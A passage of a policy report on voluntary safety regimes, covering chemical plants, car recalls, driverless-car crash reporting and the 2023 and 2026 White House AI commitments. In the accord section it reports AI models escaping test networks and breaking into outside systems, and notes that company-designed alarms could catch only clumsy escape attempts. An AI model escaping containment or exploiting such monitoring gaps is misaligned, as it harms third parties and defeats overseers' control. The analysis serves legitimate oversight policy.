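Studies of other voluntary environmental programmes are just as mixed. In 1991 the EPA invited companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by a third and then by half, in a scheme called 33/50. Draft papers by Li and colleagues and by Vidovic and colleagues list several studies that found the scheme reduced pollution and several that found it did not. Sustainable Slopes, a programme for ski resorts, showed no clear benefit. The most systematic studies of ISO 14001, an environmental management standard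 with independent audits, found that certified plants cut their emissions more than others did.

Both reviews link the failures to programmes in which participants checked themselves and faced no penalty. Andrew King, who co-wrote the first Responsible Care study, reaches a similar view in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. He finds that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and that they judge compliance clearly and impartially. The more successful programmes often use outside checkers and give members a place to negotiate new rules.

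Responsible Care's record after 2005 suggests that outside audits are not enough by themselves. Its audits were similar to those for ISO 14001, but companies had chosen ISO 14001 for its own sake. What the auditor checks and what a company loses by failing also matter.

### An investigator without powers to regulate

Chemical plants also have a body for learning from failures, the US Chemical Safety Board. Congress created it in 1990 on the model of the NTSB, and it began work in 1998. It can demand documents and question witnesses after an accident, but it can't fine companies or make rules. After an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City in 2005, the board blamed cost-cutting and production pressure from senior executives as well as failures at the plant.

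BP accepted the board's urgent recommendation to set up an independent panel on its safety culture. Regulators have sometimes been harder to persuade. In 2006 the board asked OSHA for a general rule on combustible dust, which can explode in places such as sugar refineries. In 2013 the board formally judged OSHA's response unacceptable because OSHA had not issued one. The White House proposed closing the board in 2025, arguing that it duplicated work by the EPA and OSHA.

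### Applying the results to AI developers

The California study used 818 workplaces and a decade of insurance claims, yet its results were too imprecise to distinguish a 2 percent improvement from an 18 percent one. A comparison among the few frontier AI developers would be far less precise.

A regulator could instead randomize inspections within each company, for example by choosing at random which of a developer's products or business customers to inspect. That might show whether inspection reduces common failures such as leaks of personal data. It could not show whether inspection reduces a danger in the underlying model, because the inspected and uninspected products share that model.

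King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because a law required every large plant to report its emissions in the same units. They remarked that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI is currently one of them because developers have no common measure of harm to report, so a voluntary code for AI could fail, as Responsible Care did on pollution, without anyone being able to prove it.

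The chemical studies suggest that voluntary promises are more reliable when keeping them also saves companies money, since members kept the promise that did. AI developers have a similar interest in protecting their model weights from theft, so a voluntary security standard would probably work fairly well. A promise to postpone a profitable release for more testing seems less likely to be kept because, like buying a scrubber for an unregulated chemical, it would cost the company money and no law would require it.

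Inspection is harder to apply to AI. An OSHA inspector looks for missing guardrails and exposed wiring, which are known causes of frequent injuries. Nobody has a comparable list of causes for loss of control over a model. Even in a chemical plant, a fall in ordinary injuries is poor evidence that rare disasters have become less likely.

Publicity might work better, because AI companies compete for a small number of researchers who can easily leave. These researchers could have the kind of leverage that unions had in Johnson's study if someone with access to the company finds the failure and is free to publish it.

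## Seat belts, recalls and crash reports for driverless cars

In 1956 Ford sold seat belts as a $9 extra and built an advertising campaign around safety. It gave Ford no advantage over its rivals, and the company soon cut it back. In 1959 Volvo introduced the three-point belt, which holds the chest as well as the hips, and let competitors copy the design for free. In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) uses both episodes to argue that governments should reward AI companies for safety work with tax credits, public contracts and awards. Volvo became famous for safe cars, so safety did eventually help at least one company sell cars.

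But Volvo's free design did not put belts in every car. Federal law required them in new passenger cars from 1968, nine years after the design appeared. Most American carmakers had made front lap belts standard in 1964, though not purely by choice, since many states had already passed laws requiring them. Only about 14 percent of Americans wore belts in 1983, the year before New York passed the first state law requiring drivers to wear them. More than 90 percent do now, and laws, publicity and more comfortable belts all contributed to the increase.

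### Voluntary and ordered recalls

A carmaker that finds a safety defect in its cars must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and repair them for free. Some companies recall cars on their own initiative, and others wait until NHTSA makes them. Haunschild and Rhee (2004), in *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning*, asked whether companies learn more from voluntary or forced recalls. They used every recall by companies that sold passenger cars in the United States between 1966 and 1999.

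Earlier theories disagreed on whether companies learn more from voluntary or mandatory recalls. A company that chooses to act may work harder to find the cause, while one under orders may become defensive and do the minimum. But an order could also shock a complacent company into investigating thoroughly. Haunschild and Rhee tested whether a carmaker's later recall rate fell as it gained experience of each kind of recall. They adapted their method from studies of factories, which often become more efficient as they build more of a product.

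Voluntary recalls reduced a company's later ordered recalls more than ordered recalls did. Haunschild and Rhee attribute at least part of the difference to companies learning less deeply from recalls they were forced to make. For example, a company that NHTSA orders to replace a cracked bolt might simply replace it, while a company acting by choice might also ask why its inspectors missed the crack. The effect differed between carmakers with a broad range of models and those that specialised.

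This is some of the best evidence for the voluntary side, because it covers a whole industry over more than three decades. Its weakness is that it measures ordered recalls rather than defects. Suppose a carmaker has ten serious defects a year and waits for NHTSA to act on five of them. If it later recalls nine on its own initiative, its ordered recalls fall from five to one, but it still has ten defects a year. Owners benefit from the quicker repairs, but the company has not necessarily learned to make safer cars.

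NHTSA could also order these companies to recall their cars if they ignored a defect. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks that drivers were paying attention. Tesla disagreed with the findings of NHTSA's two-year investigation but agreed to a voluntary recall to resolve it. Four months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was good enough, because drivers had continued to crash.

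*The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls* (2022) found that the volume of news coverage influenced companies' voluntary recalls for severe defects but not recalls that regulators imposed.

### Self-assessments for driverless cars

NHTSA began with a voluntary approach to driverless cars. In September 2017 it invited companies to publish safety self-assessments on 12 topics, including how a car detects obstacles, what it does when its system fails and what data it records. NHTSA estimated that each assessment would take about 600 hours to prepare, but it did not check the contents.

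By November 2019 only 16 companies had filed a safety assessment, while 62 had permits to test in California, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2019). NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) reports that 27 of 59 active companies had filed one after seven years. Two of the 27 had only an ordinary web page, and four of the links no longer worked. NHTSA knew of none that had updated its full assessment, although driving software changes constantly.

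The assessments varied widely in content. The Eno Center for Transportation (2018) found that most early ones barely acknowledged the need to measure safety. The delivery-robot company Nuro, for instance, wrote that it judged its success by "how many people's lives are substantially improved by our products" but did not explain how to measure this. Later assessments generally contained more information. An NTSB investigator, quoted in FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety*, described some as detailed and technical and others as "marketing brochures".

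The NTSB examined the self-assessments after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. In *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, it judged that they had "a very limited benefit". It recommended that NHTSA make them compulsory and evaluate whether each company had adequate safeguards. Laing (2020) reported in *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture* that Uber expanded its own assessment in August 2020, but only after the NTSB had partly blamed Uber's policies for the death.

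In 2025 NHTSA renewed the scheme and kept it voluntary. It argued that the assessments let companies explain their approach to the public without revealing trade secrets, and that some states may consider them when deciding whether to issue permits. A weak assessment could hurt a company's chances of getting a permit in those states, but elsewhere a company could leave out an awkward fact, or file nothing, without penalty.

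### The order to report crashes

On 29 June 2021 NHTSA ordered named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. Congress had already given it the power to demand reports from anyone, so it did not need a new law. The first report on a driverless car arrived two weeks later. By 2026 the order covered 106 companies, and NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimated that they would send about 9,600 reports and updates a year.

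The order covers *driver-assistance systems*, such as Tesla's Autopilot, which can steer and control speed but need a human to watch the road. It also covers *automated driving systems*, such as those in driverless taxis, which do all the driving in at least some conditions. A company must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Otherwise, it could leave out crashes in which the system handed control back to the driver moments before impact.

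Companies must also report crashes they have not verified, including those they learn about from a customer's complaint or a news story. Under NHTSA's older, much looser rules, manufacturers reported every three months, did not have to identify cars with automated systems, and could leave out a death unless someone had alleged a defect.

NHTSA published the first data in June 2022. It had received reports of 392 crashes involving driver assistance, including 273 from Tesla and 90 from Honda. Three quarters of those reports did not record how badly anyone was hurt, according to Deseret News, but the rest included six deaths. Companies had also reported 130 crashes involving automated driving systems, and Smart Cities Dive wrote that only one was known to have caused a serious injury. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, reported 62 of the 130, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Tesla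 reported most automated system-related crashes, NHTSA says* (2022).

NHTSA has since used the driver-assistance reports in many investigations to decide where to look. Its other powers let it demand more data and order a recall.

### What Cruise left out

On the night of 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car began pulling over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

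When Cruise staff met regulators the next day, many people at the company already knew about the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said Cruise had shown it a video that ended when the car first stopped. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that staff had tried to play the full video, but a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing it all. Staff did not mention the dragging aloud. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA, even though the standing order required an account of the crash.

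The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and then obtained the full video from Cruise. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars to correct the software. Its chief executive resigned in November.

| Authority | Penalty for Cruise |
|---|---|
| California DMV | Suspension of driverless permits |
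| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million and closer supervision |
| US Justice Department | $500,000 after Cruise admitted filing a false report |

The fines came to about $2.1 million, a small sum compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on Cruise. Losing the permits hurt Cruise much more because it could no longer carry passengers in its main market. General Motors stopped funding the driverless taxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the cost of expansion.

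NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* index lists General Motors, Cruise's parent company, as having published a self-assessment. Neither this nor the reporting order made Cruise candid after a crash, but the order made the omission an offence that prosecutors could pursue. Officials also had other ways to find out what had happened, because the crash took place on a public street and the car had recorded it.

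### Looser reporting rules in 2025

NHTSA eased the reporting order in June 2025. Some people had expected the new administration to repeal it, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*.

| Crash | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist | Report within one day, update within ten | Report within five days |
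| An airbag inflates | Report within five days | No change |
| A tow truck removes a vehicle, automated driving | Report within five days | No change |
| A tow truck removes a vehicle, driver assistance | Report within five days | No report for this reason alone |
| Other crashes, automated driving | Report all of them monthly | Report monthly, except for most minor crashes in which another vehicle hit the automated one |

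Companies had complained that the one-day deadline forced them to keep staff available on weekends and holidays. NHTSA replied in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026) that it often took several days to follow up anyway, and that most companies called it directly after a particularly serious crash. It expects the changes to cut companies' reporting time from about 31,300 hours a year to 19,200.

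The longer deadline is probably a small loss, since Cruise's report was incomplete rather than late. The maximum penalties remain substantial. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) allows fines of up to $27,874 a day for each late, incomplete or untruthful report, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

### What the reports cannot measure

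The most common complaint about the data is that companies do not have to say how far their cars drive. Suppose one company has 60 crashes in 30 million miles and another has 10 in 2 million miles. The first would report six times as many crashes, even though it has 2 per million miles and the second has 5. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that crash counts help researchers spot problems but can't show which system is safer unless they also know how much, and where, each one drives.

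Companies have not reliably filled this gap voluntarily. California requires them to report mileage while testing, but not once they have a permit for commercial deployment. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that companies stopped reporting it to the state at that point. Waymo publishes its mileage, and its figures show far fewer serious injuries than human drivers cause over the same distance. But a company with a good record has a reason to publish it, so readers can learn little from Waymo's figures about companies that publish nothing.

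NHTSA replied in 2026 that the order is an early-warning system for defects and was never meant to rank companies. The agency can ask for mileage when it investigates. That is a reasonable defence of the order as a way to find defects, but without mileage figures the public cannot compare companies or tell whether an increase in crashes reflects more driving. An operator of driverless taxis already knows how far its fleet has travelled, so reporting the total would take very little work.

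Some companies are also much better than others at detecting crashes. A car that sends data to its manufacturer can report an inflated airbag within minutes. Another manufacturer may hear about a similar crash only if the owner complains, and the owner may not mention that the driver-assistance system was on. NHTSA warns in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that a company with better data may report more crashes for that reason alone. Tesla's 273 crashes in the first set of data therefore do not show that its system was more dangerous than Honda's. The NTSB found that cars, unlike airliners, did not have to record how their automated systems were operating, and has asked for rules requiring them to.

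NHTSA's crash-reporting order does not cover near misses, because a reportable crash must involve physical contact. NHTSA rejected a request to add them, because of the extra work for companies. A driverless car that blocks a fire engine may endanger people without hitting anything. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites a list of 55 reports of driverless cars interfering with San Francisco's fire department. The US Department of Transportation has urged developers to fix the problem, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*.

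NHTSA also rejected independent checks on the reports, arguing that they would delay urgent information and that it already compares reports with police records, news stories and complaints. The Cruise case partly supports this argument, since officials did discover the omission. But such comparisons work best when there are witnesses, and there may be none outside the company when an AI system fails on the company's own computers.

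The order will lapse in April 2028 unless NHTSA renews it or turns it into a permanent regulation, which it plans to do. No federal rule yet requires a driverless car to pass a driving test, nine years after NHTSA invited the first self-assessments, but the agency is considering how to test whether an automated system drives safely. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (July 2026) reported that the Trump administration was developing safety requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road.

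## What AI companies promised the White House in 2023 and 2026

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight promises to the Biden White House about how they would test, protect and explain their most advanced models. In September 2026 six companies signed a shorter agreement with President Trump, after AI agents from several of them got into outside computer systems. Like NHTSA's self-assessments for driverless cars, both agreements were voluntary and had no penalty for breaking a promise.

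### The eight promises of 2023

The companies promised to:

- have people attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice called *red-teaming*;
- share information about risks with one another and with governments;
- protect the weights of unreleased models from theft;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- mark AI-made images and sound so that people can recognise them;
- publish what their models can and can't do;
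- research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
- use AI on large problems such as climate change and cancer.

The other four companies that made the promises in July 2023 were Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Inflection. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The promises were to last until regulations on the same subjects took effect.

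The July version covered only models more powerful than anything the industry had yet produced, so, read literally, it excluded a new model that was very good but not the best. In September the White House changed this to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best one, but it did not set up any way to monitor whether companies kept their word.

### How the companies scored

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani checked for themselves whether companies had kept their promises. They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company offers rewards for reporting flaws, and searched for evidence up to the end of 2024. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, not leaks or news reports, showed that it had done what it promised.

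Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. That is a lot of disagreement for yes-or-no questions, and the researchers attributed much of it to the promises' vague wording. It is unclear, for example, what would prove that a company "protects children".

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent (25 of 30 points), followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple scored lowest with 13 percent, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

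| Promise | Average score | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-made images and sound | 92% | Half the companies made no models of this kind and mostly earned the points automatically |
| Publish what models can and can't do | 64% | All 16 described capabilities, but only five published safety evaluations |
| Research risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
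| Share information | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
| Red-team models | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every danger on the White House's list |
| Work on society's large problems | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
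| Protect model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

The 17 percent figure for protecting weights comes from the study's summary. The detailed results show 23 percent because Palantir receives full marks there and zero in the summary, but protecting weights ranks last with either figure.

The overall average slightly overstates how well the companies did, because many of them satisfied the four indicators on marking images and sound without doing anything. Excluding those indicators lowers the average to about 47 percent.

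### Hidden compliance and the missing comparison

Only one of the eight promises was to publish something, so a company could have kept the other seven without disclosing it and scored zero on them. This matters most for the security of model weights, since describing defences in detail can help a thief. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to guard their weights, so the low score for weight security is weak evidence that they guarded them badly. It is better evidence that they were too secretive, because each of the three security measures the researchers looked for had been disclosed by at least one company.

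The scoring could also be generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child exploitation. But the researchers did not accept every claim companies made. Salesforce cited a programme that rewards people for finding security flaws, but got no point because it did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

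Companies that signed in July 2023 scored higher on average (69 percent) than those that signed that September (45 percent). The gap was larger between members and nonmembers of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI. The six members averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 percent.

The higher scores of forum members and early signatories look like a selection effect rather than a result of joining the forum or signing early. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories' ordinary business already fitted the promises better. The White House also approached these companies first partly because they led the field, and large developers have more staff to write safety documents. In addition, companies could earn one of the 30 points largely by belonging to the forum, which accounts for about three of the 34 percentage points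 between members and the rest.

The study has no scores from before July 2023, so it can't show whether the promises changed anything. Some of the pattern resembles Responsible Care's, whose members did better on the promise that saved them money. Every company described what its models could do, which also advertises them, while few published safety evaluations. But self-interest doesn't explain everything, because half the companies showed no sign of offering rewards for reporting flaws in their AI, even though such rewards are cheap and useful to the company.

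The researchers recommended that promises in future agreements be *precise*, with a specific goal and a description of the evidence that would show success. Promises should also be *targeted*, so that a company that mostly builds on other companies' models does not promise to protect model weights it does not have. Finally, they should be publicly *verifiable*. Six months after signing, for instance, companies could publish a report listing what they had done and whether they had changed anything because of the promise.

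### The accord of September 2026

The companies wrote much of the next agreement themselves. According to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026), the idea came from a conversation between Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, and House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner. Zuckerberg circulated a draft, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gathered support for it. Administration officials also helped shape the text.

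On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his administration's term for AI) after lunch with company executives. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia also signed. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the heads of Microsoft attended the lunch, but neither company signed. Both had been among the first seven companies to sign the 2023 commitments.

Their absence leaves a gap, because both companies develop their own models and sell other developers' models through their cloud services. It also lets researchers compare large AI companies inside the agreement with large ones outside it, which they could not do in 2023. However, two companies make a very small comparison group, and either could still join.

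The accord has four layers of controls. Suppose a developer is testing a new model's hacking skills on a sealed network, and the model finds a way onto the internet. The company's own controls should detect this and stop it. A separate internal team checks that the alarms work and that engineers fix the fault. An outside auditor or evaluator then independently assesses the controls. Finally, a committee of independent board members receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company has dealt with the problem.

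Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects the accord's wording about models that hack other systems to a series of disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic alone had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test and then got into other organisations' systems.

Under the agreement, an auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", a phrase quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). But the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If it designed its alarms to catch only clumsy escape attempts by a model, an auditor could truthfully report that they worked even though a skilful model had escaped. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has the same weakness.

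The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write standards and best practices. They accepted that turning the four layers into law might eventually make sense, but said they would carry them out whether or not that happened.

### What could hold the companies to it

The accord has no penalties, so if a company never appoints an auditor, no one can fine it or stop it from releasing a model for that reason. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes him praising the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

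Wildeford argues in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that a public promise puts a company's reputation at stake and invites the government to act if the company backs out. Negligence law also puts some pressure on companies. If five developers hire competent auditors and the sixth does not, a person harmed by the sixth company's model could cite that in a lawsuit.

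Existing law also covers some harms, regardless of what companies have promised. When a political consultant used a clone of President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting, the Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million under a 1991 law on robocalls. But such penalties come after the harm, while the accord is meant to catch a dangerous fault early.

Wildeford worries most that companies can leave voluntary agreements whenever they like. In 2018, after protests by its employees, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It dropped the promise in early 2025, citing competition and the state of the world. Google may have had good reasons, and the freedom to change course is part of the appeal of a voluntary promise. But a safety promise is most useful when competition makes it hard to keep, which is also when a company has most reason to drop it.

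The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a September 2026 poll in which 73 percent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. The companies therefore had reason to show that they were acting, and perhaps to head off a law. The signatories disagreed in public about what came next. Zuckerberg and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were already "accepting responsibility" for safety. If Congress comes to share Sacks's view, the threat of regulation will weaken, and the companies will have less reason to keep the promise.

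### Deadlines for December and January

The accord originally had no dates. In October Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. On 3 December it met the six companies, with SpaceX, which owns xAI, now representing Elon Musk's side. They agreed on the dates that Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

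| What each company should have | By |
|---|---|
| A safety-monitoring team of its own staff | 31 December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum standards that those controls must meet | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (a target) | 31 January 2027 |

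The last promise is weaker than the rest, because the companies only "will aim" to hold the board meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies must also hire auditors by a set date, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An auditor who starts on 31 December will have had only a month when the board committee meets to review compliance, so the committee will probably spend its first meeting on plans.

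The dates make the accord more *precise*, the first quality that Wang and colleagues recommended. If a company names its auditor, anyone can tell whether it hired one by December 31. But the substance is still vague. "Minimum internal standards" could mean a tested rule that cuts off a model's internet access within seconds, or a page of principles. Each company sets its own standards, much as Responsible Care's members chose their own targets for reducing waste.

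The accord is better targeted than the 2023 promises. It is aimed at companies that train and deploy frontier models, and it leaves out broader public benefits such as research on climate change. Nvidia fits less well than the other companies because it mainly sells chips, though it also makes models. An agreement tailored to Nvidia's role might have covered who can buy large numbers of chips.

The 2026 promises are little more *verifiable* than the 2023 ones. The signatories wrote that the four layers would give the public confidence in the technology, but they did not promise to publish the auditors' findings, which go to the company's own board. Wang and colleagues suggested a public report six months after signing. That report would be due at the end of March 2027, but no company has to write one. The 2023 promises at least included public reporting on each model's limits and safety tests.

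### Government review before release

The government has a separate voluntary scheme for examining models itself. An executive order in June 2026 directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework for early access. Under the framework, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). Officials went over the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House on 4 August.

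The National Security Agency could bring knowledge and independence that a company's own auditor lacks. It knows a great deal about cyberattacks, including secrets it can't share with a private firm, and it doesn't depend on AI companies for its income. Thirty days is enough time to run many tests, though a company competing closely with its rivals might not want to lose that time.

The government has kept the details private, and Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller AI companies are unhappy about it. There are good reasons to hide the tests themselves, since attackers could learn what to try from a published list of hacking tests, and developers could train their models to pass them. The reasons for keeping the procedure secret are less clear. Outsiders can't tell whether the review has ever changed a release if they don't know which companies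 took part, what officials looked for or what happened when they found a problem.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An *external auditor* is an outside organisation that checks whether a developer complies with a standard, promise or law. Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, so it can pick a firm it expects to be lenient, limit what the firm sees and replace it the following year.

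An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much the way auditors are chosen, paid and checked can affect their honesty. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers then assigned the auditors by chance, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. The auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

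The lesson from Gujarat applies only partly to AI. The auditors there measured something simple against a limit the state could enforce. AI auditors have no agreed limit to measure against, and few firms have the skill to do the work, so assigning them at random might send an incompetent firm to the most dangerous developer. But the six companies could now set up a central fund and repeat checks by a second firm without any new law.

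To judge whether a company handles risk well, an independent auditor also needs to see its security, its unreleased models and the discussions in which managers decide whether to go ahead. An auditor who sees only public products will miss models that the company uses internally, and several of the 2026 failures happened during testing, before any customer was involved.

Anthropic and OpenAI have partly done this by letting evaluators work inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would have access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

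OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within an agreed scope |
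| Can the company block a report? | No | They publish independently |
| Can it remove material? | Narrow redactions | Confidential information |
| Can it ask for a delay? | Not in the announced terms | Yes |

The right to publish findings matters more than the accord's reports to a board. If METR finds that Anthropic's controls fail, customers and legislators can learn about it even if the board doesn't want them to. Delaying publication can be harmless when it gives engineers time to fix a flaw, but it can also keep a warning from the public until a model is already on sale.

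Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom bank regulators place inside large banks. The access may be similar, but a bank examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to change. METR can only publish its findings and hope that someone acts on them. The NTSB has the same limitation, but it has a legal right to obtain evidence. METR has no such right, and Anthropic is free to end the arrangement.

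The accord probably deserves limited credit for these agreements. Anthropic announced its arrangement only 16 days after signing, so talks about giving outsiders employee-like access had probably begun before it signed. If Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX give outside auditors similar access by January, that will be better evidence that the accord changed what companies do.

### An industry body, private regulators or insurers

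The six companies' regular meetings on standards could grow into a permanent body. In June 2026 Google proposed an industry-backed standards organisation for AI. Such an organisation could write one set of tests for everyone, so that "minimum internal standards" would mean the same thing at each company. It could also choose the auditors and pay them from members' fees, which would remove much of the problem found in Gujarat.

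The companies would still pay for the body and probably supply most of its experts, and together they could keep its standards low. Antitrust law might also stop rivals from agreeing to delay their products, even for safety. INPO overcame some of these problems in nuclear power, but the NRC backed it, and every operator would have had to help pay for a disaster at any plant.

American stockbrokers have a self-regulatory body that the government controls more directly. Firms that deal with the public must join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes rules, inspects members and can fine or expel them. Members pay for it, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it and must approve most of its rules. Congress would have to pass a law to make membership in a similar AI body compulsory. Trump told reporters in September that he was considering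 a 10-person board to police AI safety, but he did not describe its powers.

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes several private regulators instead of one. The government would set a target, such as a maximum rate of some harm, and license private firms that could meet it. AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of these firms but could choose which. The firms would compete to find cheaper and better methods, which would suit a field where nobody yet knows the best way to test a model. California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, originally proposed a voluntary version. The state would have approved private bodies to certify AI systems, and certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and damage.

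LawAI, the legal research group that studied Europe's reporting rules, has objected that private overseers of this kind have a conflict of interest because their income comes from the companies they oversee. If a developer can choose between a strict overseer and a lenient one, and both offer the same legal protection, the strict one will lose customers. The government could take away a lenient overseer's licence, but only after noticing the leniency. When disasters are rare, careful and careless overseers could have equally clean records for years.

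LawAI's alternative is insurance. An insurer also takes money from the developer, but it has to pay if the developer causes harm, so a lenient inspection can cost it a lot. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $1 billion and sees a 1 percent chance each year of paying the full amount. It needs to charge at least $10 million a year. If better controls halve the risk, the expected cost falls to $5 million, and the insurer can offer a discount to any developer that adopts them. It can also refuse to cover a developer that won't let its inspectors in.

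This works only up to the limit of the policy. If an accident did $20 billion of damage, the insurer in this example would still pay only $1 billion, so it has far too little reason to worry about the worst cases. Insurers would also struggle to set a price, because they estimate risk from past claims and there are hardly any for frontier AI. And developers need insurance only if courts can hold them liable or a law makes them buy it. Insurance is therefore promising for moderate and fairly frequent harms, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's data, but much less so for catastrophes, which are the main reason for treating frontier AI differently from other software.

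### Bills that would make checks compulsory

Congress could turn parts of the accord into law, as its signatories acknowledged. The closest match is the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It combines transparency requirements with independent audits by licensed verifiers. Licensing would address a weakness of the accord, which sets no qualifications for auditors. The companies have been trying to influence the outcome. OpenAI published its own plan for a federal framework on 2 June, the day after the executive order, and its chief executive met congressional leaders the same week (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

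A stricter bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would put the government in charge of testing. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. Developers of the most advanced models would have to submit them to a Department of Energy testing programme before release, and a company that released one without doing so would be fined at least $1 million a day. This would avoid the problem of companies paying their own auditors, but the department would need to hire enough people who understand the models. Representative Moran's incident-reporting bill would not require audits.

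Congress had passed none of these by early December 2026. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The companies' deadline for hiring auditors falls three days earlier, so the next Congress will start with some evidence about whether they kept their easiest promise.

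## AI companies' own safety frameworks under competition

In September 2023, two months after the first White House promises, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a more detailed set of rules for itself. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted similar safety frameworks. In these frameworks, unlike in the White House promises, each company states in advance which findings would make it change its plans.

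### From a test to a decision

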